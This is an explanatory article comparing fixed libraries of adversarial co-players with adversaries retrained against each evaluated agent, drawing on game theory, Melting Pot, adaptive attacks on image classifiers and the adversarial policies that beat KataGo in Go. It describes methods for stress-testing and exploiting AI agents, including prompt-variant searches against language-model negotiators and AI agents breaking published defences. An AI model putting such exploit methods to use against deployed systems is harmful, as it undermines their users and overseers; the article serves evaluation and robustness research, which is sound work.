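# Fixed adversary suites versus adversaries retrained against each evaluated agent

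## What fixed and retrained adversaries measure

When an AI agent bargains, trades or plays a game, its results depend partly on what other agents do. Developers therefore test such agents against opponents meant to expose their weaknesses. They can use the same library of hostile opponents for every agent, or train a new opponent against each agent to fit its habits. The two tests can give very different results for the same agent, and researchers who study games, image classifiers and language models disagree about which to trust more.

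The evaluated agent is the one under test. A co-player is any other agent acting in the same game or task, and an adversary is a co-player built or trained to make the evaluated agent do badly or to profit at its expense. A fixed suite is a stored set of adversaries that testers use unchanged on every agent. A retrained adversary is trained against one particular agent. Its training recipe covers the algorithm, the starting point, the budget and the adversary's access to the evaluated agent.

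The theory behind both tests comes from two-player zero-sum games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) describes these as games whose payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is an equal loss for the other. Rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker are examples. Many interactions between deployed agents are instead mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. The measures below are harder to interpret in those games, because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving (Gleave, Dennis et al., *Adversarial Policies*, 2019).

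### Why testers freeze the agent

When two agents learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A tester can remove this difficulty by freezing the evaluated agent, so that its weights or program stay the same across games. The agent then behaves like part of the adversary's environment, with action probabilities that depend on the situation but don't change over time.

Gleave and colleagues write this down for a two-player game. Let T(s, a, b) give the odds of the next state when the game stands in state s, the adversary does a and the evaluated agent does b. If the agent picks b by a fixed rule π, the adversary faces a simpler transition rule that depends only on its own action:

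T′(s, a) = average of T(s, a, b) over moves b drawn from π(b | s)

The adversary's reward simplifies in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ordinary learning algorithms apply to it directly. The reduction also works with more players if all but one keep their policies fixed. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) uses it for the seven-player game Diplomacy.

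A frozen agent can still react, because its rule may depend on the past. A language model with fixed weights, for example, responds to what its counterpart has just written. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from old competitions that play 1,000-round matches, and many of them choose each move based on earlier ones. The adversary has to treat this history as part of the state. The problem remains one-player but can become very large, because a memory of only ten rounds allows about 3.5 billion histories.

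The tester also has to hold constant how the agent picks its moves. The agent in *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which plays competitive Pokémon, computes a mix of moves for each turn. When the agent drew at random from the full mix, a well-informed opponent gained 0.0004 per decision on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. When the agent used the same solver but always submitted its top-rated move, the opponent gained 0.117, nearly three hundred times as much.

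There is a practical reason for freezing as well as a mathematical one. Gleave and colleagues observe that engineers working on safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it to prevent further training from introducing new faults.

### Best response and exploitability

The adversary that a tester would most like to have is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against the frozen agent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use it to define how far an agent falls short of safe play in a two-player zero-sum game:

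exploitability(π) = v − u(π, b(π))

Here b(π) is the best response to agent π, and u(π, b(π)) is the agent's average result against it. The value of the game, v, is the most that any strategy can guarantee whatever the opponent does, so exploitability is never negative. When the two seats differ, as in poker, testers average over both.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The value of the game is 0, because a player who picks all three moves with equal odds breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose also that an agent plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, and that its developer has a fixed suite of two adversaries, "always paper" and "always scissors". The last row of the table shows a third adversary that is not in the suite.

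| Adversary | Wins when the agent plays | Loses when the agent plays | Adversary's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | rock (20%) | scissors (60%) | −0.4 |
| Always scissors | paper (20%) | rock (20%) | 0 |
| Always rock | scissors (60%) | paper (20%) | +0.4 |

The suite wins nothing from this agent on average, so a developer who tested only against the suite would pass it. A learner that starts from random play tries all three moves, earns the most with rock and ends up playing only rock, winning 0.4 per round. No mixture of moves can do better, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the three moves' payoffs. "Always rock" is therefore the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4.

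Adding a program that always plays rock would have fixed the suite. The collection of Lanctot and colleagues includes such a program, as well as this agent, under the name R226BOT. R226BOT's worst result against the collection is a loss of 399.8 points over 1,000 rounds, the same 0.4 per round. Lanctot and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that a collection measures exploitability well only if it contains programs that exploit the agent's mistakes.

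Exploitability measures only worst-case performance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks moves uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0 but never profits from a weak opponent. Timbers and colleagues point out that in chess, a strong player with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one who always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They propose also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit. Unlike a fixed suite, a retrained adversary provides this figure as a by-product of its training.

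### Why both tests give only a lower bound

Finding the exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible play. This is fast in small games. Timbers and colleagues report 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker used in research. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to visit. In large games, testers therefore substitute another adversary for the best response, and the resulting figure can underestimate how exploitable the agent is but cannot overestimate it.

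The argument is short. The best response is, by definition, the strategy against which the agent does worst. A fixed suite is a handful of strategies out of all those an opponent could play. A retrained adversary, once its training stops, is one more. The agent does at least as well against any of them as against the worst of all, so

v − (the agent's worst average result against the adversaries tried) ≤ exploitability(π)

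and it makes no difference where the adversaries came from. In the example above, the suite gives a lower bound of 0 and the retrained adversary a lower bound of 0.4, which happens to be the true figure.

Good and bad results therefore carry different weight. An adversary that beats the agent demonstrates a weakness, so nobody has to take the tester's word for it. An adversary may fail because the agent is sound or because the adversary itself is weak. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, reports that the profit of adversaries trained against later versions of the agent dropped to about 0.25 units per round. The drop may well reflect better play by the agent, but it would also appear if the adversaries had more trouble getting started in training.

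The inequality holds for true averages, but testers work with estimates from a finite number of games. Picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates the agent's weakness. Lanctot and colleagues measured a loss of 9.31 points per 1,000 rounds for the uniformly random player, whose true exploitability is zero. They attributed this to noise and to how the random number generators work.

The retrained adversary's bound is not necessarily higher than the suite's, because training is a search that can stop in the wrong place. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a learner that tried each move once would have a one-in-five chance of seeing scissors do better than rock, and if it settled on scissors, its bound would be 0. Gleave and colleagues compared stored opponents that had learned ordinary play with retrained adversaries that had learned only to beat one agent, and found that each kind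 did better in some contests between simulated robots. In a game where one humanoid tries to run past another, the retrained adversary won 86% of the time and the stored opponent 47%. In sumo wrestling, retrained adversaries won 62% and 45% of their bouts against two of the three evaluated agents, fewer than the best stored opponents did.

Poker allows a cleaner check, because the exact exploitability of some very simple agents is known. Against an agent that always calls, matching every bet, the learner of Timbers and colleagues recovered 69% of the true exploitability, while a hand-built poker search that involves no learning recovered 99.1%. The search assumes an opponent who always calls. Against an agent that acts at random, the learner did better, recovering 98.9% compared with 64.6% for the search. In chess, the same learner found an exploit of a lightly trained agent but none once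 the agent had trained for longer. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the learner never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Their full chess agent could not beat the engine Stockfish above level 5, so a stored copy of Stockfish would probably have exposed a weakness that the learner missed.

A tester who has both figures can report the larger one, which is still a lower bound. The same is true of the largest result from several training runs. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with very large populations of agents, uses the highest result from three separately trained adversaries; the other two came within 6% of it. Such agreement is somewhat reassuring, but learners with similar starting points can all miss the same exploit.

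### Three degrees of adaptation

"Fixed" can describe either the opponents or the method that produces them, and this ambiguity has caused some confusion. A clearer question is how much the adversary adapts to the evaluated agent.

The tester builds stored opponents once and runs the same set against every agent, as with the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) says that because exploitability is hard to measure, people usually take the worst result against some set of opponents as a proxy.

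Running the same training procedure against each agent gives each one its own adversary. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps with the same algorithm and settings. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, do the equivalent for language-model agents that haggle over money. A search program writes variants of the opponent's instructions, plays them against the frozen agent, keeps the most profitable and repeats.

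AutoAttack, a set of four algorithms for attacking image classifiers, also belongs here because it computes new adversarial examples for every classifier, even though the algorithms themselves stay fixed. Adversarial examples are images with small alterations that cause a classifier to mislabel them. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks.

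Evaluators can go further by studying the agent and redesigning the attack method to suit it. Robustness researchers call this an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues read the papers and source code of thirteen published defences, guessed where each might be weak, and built an attack around the guess. They defeated all thirteen, although nearly all had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own developers, and no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

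k-Winners Take All, one of the thirteen defences, shows why a fixed attack can fail. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the error fastest. This defence makes the network's output jump about so erratically that the gradient carries no useful information. Harmful images may still exist, but the attacker needs another way to search for them. For a later defence, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the fixed suite AutoAttack succeeded 52% of the time on a standard set of images, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

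People are no longer the only ones who can redesign attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that assembles them from reusable parts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that a group of AI agents built on models of that time could break 37% of real-world defences unaided. As that share rises, redesigning the attack may become a standard procedure that a tester can run on every agent.

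Adapting the adversary more to each agent brings the measured figure closer to true exploitability if the search succeeds, but it also makes the test less uniform across agents. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats tests against non-adaptive attacks as a bare minimum of "very limited utility". Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, worry that static opponents reward programs for fitting those opponents' peculiar flaws. Yet Lanctot and colleagues, who had trained eight learners against each of their programs, went back to the stored library for most of their comparisons because it needed far fewer resources and gave consistent enough results. A developer looking for faults, a buyer comparing two products and a regulator who must treat every firm alike could each receive both figures for the same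 agent, one reassuring and one not, and have to decide which to rely on.

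## The case for a fixed library of adversarial co-players

A buyer comparing two negotiating agents wants to know which one is easier to exploit. If both face the same opponents under the same rules, a difference in their scores comes from the agents or from chance, and playing more games reduces the part due to chance. If each faces its own specially trained adversary, one agent may look safer only because its adversary was poorly trained. Supporters of fixed suites add that the tests take little compute to run, that other people can repeat them years later, and that anyone can examine the opponents.

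Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) make this case in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* for agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They complain that the field had no accepted benchmark, so researchers could not compare algorithms like for like. They wanted something like ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Their suite, Melting Pot, is the most developed fixed library for mixed-motive games.

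### Axelrod's tournaments

The approach goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and leaves the other player with 0. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Axelrod collected programs, mostly from game theorists, and played each against all the others. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), although the 62 entrants had been able to study the results of the first tournament.

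The programs from the second tournament still exist, so Knight, Campbell and colleagues were able to run it another 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit for tat again had the highest average score, and most programs finished within three places of their original rank. But chance affected who won. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had fixed a bug in its code, a variable with no starting value, but they can't tell whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

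Even a small library can be informative. Axelrod calculated that a program's scores against five of the others accounted for 98% of the variation in overall scores. The same five accounted for 96% in the reruns.

These rankings depend on the opponents, though, and most of Axelrod's were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer programs to the field, tit for tat still won in at least 60% of the combinations. When they added all 209 newer programs, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth.

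### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot combines two parts into a test:

substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the map, objects and movement rules of a small two-dimensional game world. The background population is a stored set of co-players, which Leibo and colleagues call bots. The agents under test form the focal population.

In the substrate Clean Up, for example, seven players earn a reward for each apple they pick in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. Players must leave the orchard to clean it, so each would prefer to pick apples while somebody else cleans. One scenario places four focal agents with three bots that only ever pick apples. Another places three focal agents with four bots that spend most of their time cleaning.

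The scenario with three free riders is in resident mode because focal agents outnumber bots, and the one with four cleaners is in visitor mode because bots are the majority. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both modes with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. A third type of scenario has no bots. Every player is a copy of one focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

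The score is the focal population's per-capita return. If m of the players are focal and Rᵢ is the total reward that player i can expect in an episode, then

score = (1/m) × (sum of Rᵢ over the m focal players)

The bots' rewards don't count towards this score. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording them separately, because they can show whether the focal agents are doing well at other players' expense.

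The focal agents stay frozen during the test, and every entrant meets the same background population of bots. Developers may train in the substrate as much as they like beforehand, but never against those bots. The bots serve the same purpose as ImageNet's test images, which measure whether a classifier can handle pictures it has not seen.

Work on the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the rule matters. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes training new strategies on programs from a public library specifically to win tournaments. In the largest tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, trained strategies took eleven of the top sixteen places. *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) reports that one such strategy also did well outside its training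 environment. But a tournament against the opponents used in training can't show how much of a strategy's success comes from general skill and how much from familiarity with those opponents.

### Why the library needs ordinary partners too

In many mixed-motive games, an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing to cooperate with anyone. For example, an agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma never scores less than its opponent. This agent would be rated well if tested against a library of only adversaries, even though it would be a poor partner for everyone else.

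Melting Pot therefore mixes the two. Its eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has bots that always defect and bots that always cooperate. It also has "grim reciprocators", which cooperate until partners have defected on them once or twice (depending on the scenario) and then defect against everybody until the episode ends. To do well against all of these, an agent has to avoid the defectors without provoking the reciprocators.

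To build a bot, the designer first decides what it should do, then finds a reward that will produce that behaviour. The game software registers events such as one player zapping another with a beam, so a designer who wants an aggressive bot can reward it for each zap. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and connects them with a short script of "if this happens, do that" rules. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning.

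Next, designers train the bot. It will have to deal with agents it has never met, so they include training partners that are likely to resemble future focal agents. Finally, they watch the bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

This process can produce partners with abilities that current agents lack. In one harvesting game, two players share a room with two entrances, and each must trust the other to guard one entrance and not strip the apple trees. Existing algorithms rarely learned such trust, so Leibo and colleagues penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and picked apples on its own side, as a trustworthy partner would.

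### What the first tests found

Leibo and colleagues used the suite, then about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates, to test three learning algorithms: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained a selfish version of each, which learned from its own rewards, and a "prosocial" version, which learned from the average reward of its group. The prosocial agents often did better than the selfish ones among themselves but worse with strangers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial A3C agents averaged 20.0 among themselves, but 6.3 when two of the eight players were defecting bots. The selfish version scored 7.1 and 7.4 in the same two settings. Leibo and colleagues attribute similar drops in two other games to the prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

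Selfishness was not a general solution. In Clean Up, selfish V-MPO agents earned nothing, on their own or with three free riders. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned 188.6 on their own and 28.4 with the free riders. Each algorithm was trained only once per substrate, so small differences between algorithms mean little, but the drop from 188.6 to 28.4 is large.

Leibo and colleagues also made an exception to their rule against training on the test scenarios. To estimate how well an agent could do in each one, they trained A3C agents directly on it for up to a billion steps. They call these agents "exploiters", but the agents take the focal agents' seats, so they are not adversaries in the sense used in this comparison. Some scored much higher than the ordinary agents. In an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors against bots that always played rock, the specially trained agent averaged 0.60,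 compared with 0.06 for the best ordinary agent.

The special training failed, however, in a team game about holding a hill, where the agent trained on one scenario scored −990.4, the same as an agent that moved at random, while ordinary V-MPO agents scored −3.2. The bots were too strong for a beginner to learn from, whereas the V-MPO agents had started out against opponents as weak as themselves. So even a fixed suite can depend on how well a training run went, if its makers use trained agents to set the top of the scoring scale.

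### Average and worst-case scores

Suppose a library holds K scenarios and agent π scores u(π, k) in scenario k. There are two obvious ways to summarise the results:

average score = (1/K) × (sum of u(π, k) over all k)

worst-case score = the smallest of the K values u(π, k)

Agents can rank differently against adversarial co-players. Commons Harvest: Open is a Melting Pot game in which sixteen players pick apples that never grow back once a patch is bare. Two of its scenarios add bots that frequently zap other players and strip the patches. The table gives the per-capita returns of the V-MPO agents that Leibo and colleagues trained, and its last two rows come from the scenarios with bots.

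| Co-players | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Two hostile bots | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Six hostile bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Average with bots | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Worst case with bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |

The prosocial agents perform better on average but worse in the worst case. A developer who expects only an occasional adversary might reasonably choose them, but one who expects to be a target would look at the worst case.

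Adding scenarios to the library also affects the average and the worst-case score differently. Ten extra friendly partners would raise most agents' averages and could hide a serious weakness, but they could not raise the worst-case score, because adding scenarios can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged. But the minimum depends on a single scenario, so one badly made bot can determine it. Taking a minimum across different games also requires a common scale, since returns in Clean Up run into the hundreds and those in rock-paper-scissors stay close to zero. Melting Pot rescales each scenario so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1, and its headline results are averages.

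An average score can hide complete failure with some partners, even when none of them is hostile. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with four scripted partners that the agents had not met in training. One group of agents had trained with partners that all learned by playing with copies of themselves. These agents averaged 63 points, but they scored 242 with one scripted partner, 12 with another and 0 with the other two.

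### Cost, inspection and naming failures

The Overcooked result also shows how a fixed library helps with diagnosis. The agents earned nothing with two partners, both scripted to plate and serve soup but never to fetch onions. The agents had trained with partners that mostly put onions in the pot, and they almost never did it themselves, so no soup got made. A developer can tell from the partners' descriptions what went wrong and what to fix.

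Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to do this systematically for Melting Pot. They used sixteen labels to mark which of 51 scenarios demand abilities such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and estimated from an agent's scores how likely it was to have each ability. The labels were rather crude. Three applied to exactly the same scenarios, another two also matched each other, and only seven were left after they removed duplicates and labels that were not associated with lower scores. Some demands appeared in too few scenarios for the estimates to tell agents apart. Naming a failure therefore works best when the library contains several scenarios that test for it.

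An outsider can learn nearly everything about the Prisoner's Dilemma programs by examining them. Knight and colleagues print the whole four-line decision rule of Grudger, a program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. They built their public library partly because researchers who proposed new strategies often chose their own opponents and published too little for anyone to repeat the result. Most Melting Pot bots are neural networks, so outsiders can rerun them and watch them play but can't read their rules in the same way.

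Running the tests takes little compute. In the data that Tešić and colleagues used, which come from a contest with hidden co-players, most entries played 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios. That makes 4,080 episodes, or around 4 million steps if an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the usual length in the first version of Melting Pot. Leibo and colleagues used up to a billion steps to train one agent on one scenario. Building the library takes work, but it only has to be done once, and making new bots takes much less work than making new games. Leibo and colleagues compare making a new test environment to designing a computer game, whereas a different background population turns an existing game into a new test.

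### What happens when the library changes

A year later, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It added games in which players have different roles, used three training runs per baseline instead of one, and provided standard evaluation scripts so that others could report results in the same form.

The order of the algorithms also changed. In 2021 V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C third. Now A3C, with a new component and the new name ACB, was first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB rose mainly because of the new component, which helps an algorithm cope with rewards of very different sizes. They also mention changes to the computing setup and the possibility that the new scenarios were harder for OPRE. Because the agents and the test changed at the same time, we can't tell from the two rankings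 which explanation is right.

Some scenarios changed while keeping their names. In the Clean Up scenario "Focals are visited by one reciprocator", the 2021 bot cleaned the river if at least one other player was cleaning, while the 2022 bot waits until at least two are. A focal population with a single reliable cleaner would have got help from the 2021 bot but not the 2022 one, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

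Marking the top of the scale also remained a problem. In eleven scenarios, agents trained directly on the test did no better than random play, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that this makes other agents' rescaled scores look artificially high. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents obstructed them.

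All these scores come from small neural networks in simple game worlds, so they are weak evidence of how today's language-model agents would perform. The method is easier to transfer to those agents than the scores are, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) studies generalisation in them.

Leibo and colleagues trained their bots with machine learning, and in their 2021 paper they expected better learning methods to supply new background populations over time. Supporters of fixed suites thus accept that a library becomes outdated. Each replacement makes the test harder, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone has kept the old agents and can run them against the new bots.

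## The case for training a new adversary against each agent

A claim that an agent is safe in the worst case covers every opponent it could meet, including those nobody has built yet. Supporters of retrained adversaries argue that a fixed suite can't justify that claim, because the most damaging opponent differs from agent to agent. They prefer to finish the agent first and then search for the opponent that hurts it most.

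Results from competitive Pokémon show how much the worst opponent can vary. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven players of the official tournament format, in which each side brings six creatures and commands two at a time. Every pair played 100 games. One agent had trained by fictitious play, against randomly chosen past versions of itself. Another had learned to imitate human players before training the same way. A third had used the double oracle method, which also trains against past versions but calculates how often to face each one. The table shows how many games the agent in each row won against these three agents and against a simple bot with hand-written rules.

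| Evaluated agent | Rule-based bot | Fictitious play | Imitation, then fictitious play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 60 | – | 83 | 38 |
| Imitation, then fictitious play | 78 | 17 | – | 83 |
| Double oracle | 0 | 62 | 17 | – |

The lowest number in each row is in a different column, and none of the other seven players held any of the three agents to a lower number. The rule-based bot lost most of its games against the first two agents but won all 100 against the double oracle agent. A developer whose suite contained only the fictitious-play agent would have seen the double oracle agent win 62 games and might have thought it fairly safe.

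### Attacks that come after the defence

Researchers who attack image classifiers reached a similar position when they adopted adaptive attacks, each designed against one finished defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, restricts such an attacker only by a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do, such as how far it may change each pixel.

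In their view, a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to submit images and see the network's outputs. They see no point in capping the attacker's computing power, and they count a defence that takes one second to break as just as robust as one that takes ten.

Once a developer has changed a defence in response to an attack, that attack is no longer an independent test of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for another attack that accounts for the changes, and they compare the final attack to evaluating a model on test data. An adaptive attack doesn't exist until the defence is final, so unlike Melting Pot's stored bots, it doesn't rely on developers choosing not to train against it. But its result applies only to the version that the attacker studied, so any later change requires a new attack.

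Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that rescaled each image to a random size and added a random border before classifying it. Its developers had attacked it using a small set of fixed sizes and borders, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the images correctly. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye's team searched for alterations that worked on average over the whole range of random sizes and borders, and accuracy fell to zero. The developers had fitted their attack to a few sizes and borders, so the altered images often failed to fool the classifier when the defence chose different ones.

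They also recommend a stricter way of combining several attacks. Suppose that a test has four images, that one attack fools the classifier on the first two and that another fools it on the last two. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy. An attacker who can pick the better attack for each image leaves it with none. The figure to report is therefore

accuracy under attack = average over images of (the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves on that image)

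and not the lowest average that any single attack achieves. The same rule makes sense for games when an adversary can recognise its situation before choosing how to play.

Classifiers are a simple case because the attacker submits one image and gets one answer. In a game, a co-player has to carry out a plan over many moves while the evaluated agent reacts, so testers need a way to search for whole strategies.

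### Learning an approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues developed such a method for two-player zero-sum games. It combines the kind of search that chess programs use with a neural network that learns from experience, and it works as follows:

1. The tester freezes the evaluated agent and gives the adversary access to the agent's policy, meaning the odds with which it picks each move.
2. Before each of its own moves, the adversary computes what the agent probably holds. Suppose that a poker agent gets strong and weak hands equally often, and that it raises with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After a raise, the chance of a strong hand is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.
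3. The adversary draws one possible hand at random from these odds and plays the game forward in simulation. On its own turns it favours moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. On the agent's turns it takes the move from the agent's policy.
4. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates how much the adversary can expect to win from there. If the game is over, the actual result takes the place of the estimate.
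5. After many simulations, the adversary picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.
6. The network trains on the results of complete games, which improves its estimates for later searches.
7. When training ends, the tester reports the adversary's average return against the frozen agent.

An ordinary game program searches as if its opponent played about as well as it does, so its plans would never rely on a blunder that no good player makes. This adversary takes the agent's moves from the agent's own policy, so it can find such a blunder and steer towards it.

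If the agent is slow to run or returns only its chosen move, the adversary can simulate against an imitation of the agent. This makes the search less accurate, but the adversary plays the final games against the real agent, so the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues tested the method on games and agents whose exact exploitability was known. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, they used neural networks to recover about 86% to 97% of exact exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two small bluffing games. In the version published in 2022, they recovered 98% to 100% against very simple agents in Leduc poker, and 95% or more in seven small games against agents that had learned to approximate unexploitable play.

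The two versions report different results for larger poker games. Against the agent that always calls, the trained adversary won 69% of the maximum possible in 2020 and 97% in 2022, when it won 2,270 of a possible 2,330 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand. That was still slightly less than the 99% won by a hand-made heuristic. Against an agent that plays at random, the trained adversary's share fell from 98.9% to 90%. Both agents are trivial programs whose play did not change between versions, so the differences reflect changes in the adversary or its training.

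One of the 2020 comparisons supports the case for retraining directly, by showing how little a strong fixed opponent may reveal. CFR+ is an algorithm whose play becomes almost unexploitable if it runs for long enough. Timbers and colleagues had it play an agent that had learned by a standard reinforcement learning method, and it won 0.72 per seat. The agent's NashConv was 4.78. NashConv adds up what best responses would win in both seats, so the fair comparison is with half of it:

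0.72 / (4.78 / 2) = 0.72 / 2.39 ≈ 30%

The near-unexploitable opponent thus won less than a third of what was available. It plays to avoid losses against any agent, so it doesn't leave its safe strategy to exploit a particular agent's mistakes.

Two agents can be almost equally exploitable but differ in how much training an adversary needs to exploit them. Timbers and colleagues compared an agent that always folds in Leduc poker with an early, imperfect version of CFR+. Their exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the adversary needed more training to exploit the CFR+ agent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would not count this in the CFR+ agent's favor, since an attacker with enough time gains about as much from either agent. But the difference could reasonably matter to a developer whose likely attackers can do only a little training.

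The method also worked on AlphaZero-style Go programs, which learn by playing against themselves. Timbers and colleagues trained two that differed in how they learned to estimate the winner. One won 77% of their games against each other, but the adversary won about 40% of its games against this stronger program and only 20% against the weaker one. Someone choosing between the two by head-to-head results would have picked the program that looked more exploitable.

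Timbers and colleagues then trained a much stronger adversary in stages, first against a program that simulated a single line of play per move, then against 10, 50 and so on up to 800, which raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as 90% against the program without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations. On either reading, the first adversaries missed much of the weakness, so their ranking of the two programs is also uncertain.

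Part of the success in Go also came from exploiting a technicality in how computer rules score a finished game, as Timbers and colleagues found with their adversary in 2020. A developer would want to know about this fault, but it is narrower than a general weakness in play, and a small change to the program might remove it.

In chess, the 2020 method exploited an agent after 50,000 steps of training but found no weakness from 100,000 steps onwards. In no-limit poker, it found a weakness, but not the largest one. The 2022 adversary won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of the strong program Slumbot, whereas an earlier poker-specific search had won up to 4,020 from the original.

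The method also requires a lot of computing power for each new agent. The 2020 experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day, and Timbers and colleagues put the 2022 requirement at roughly 132 chips per experiment.

### Victim-play against KataGo

The best-known success of a retrained adversary is also in Go. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could submit any board position to a frozen copy of KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to its weights.

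Go programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. Wang and colleagues instead used what they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays against the frozen program and learns only from its own turns, since the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. During its search, the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This prediction leaves out KataGo's search, because simulating it in full would multiply the computation by the size of the search.

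The adversary started from random play, partly so that it would explore unusual strategies. A beginner would lose nearly every game against KataGo, which was apparently the problem in chess. Two features of the training helped with this. The network also learned to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of opponents of rising strength. The adversary first faced an early, weak checkpoint, a copy of KataGo saved partway through training. Once it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. After the newest checkpoint, it faced the same network with more and more search, up to 131,072 positions per move.

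The first exploit was crude and relied on the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

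Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned a different exploit. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

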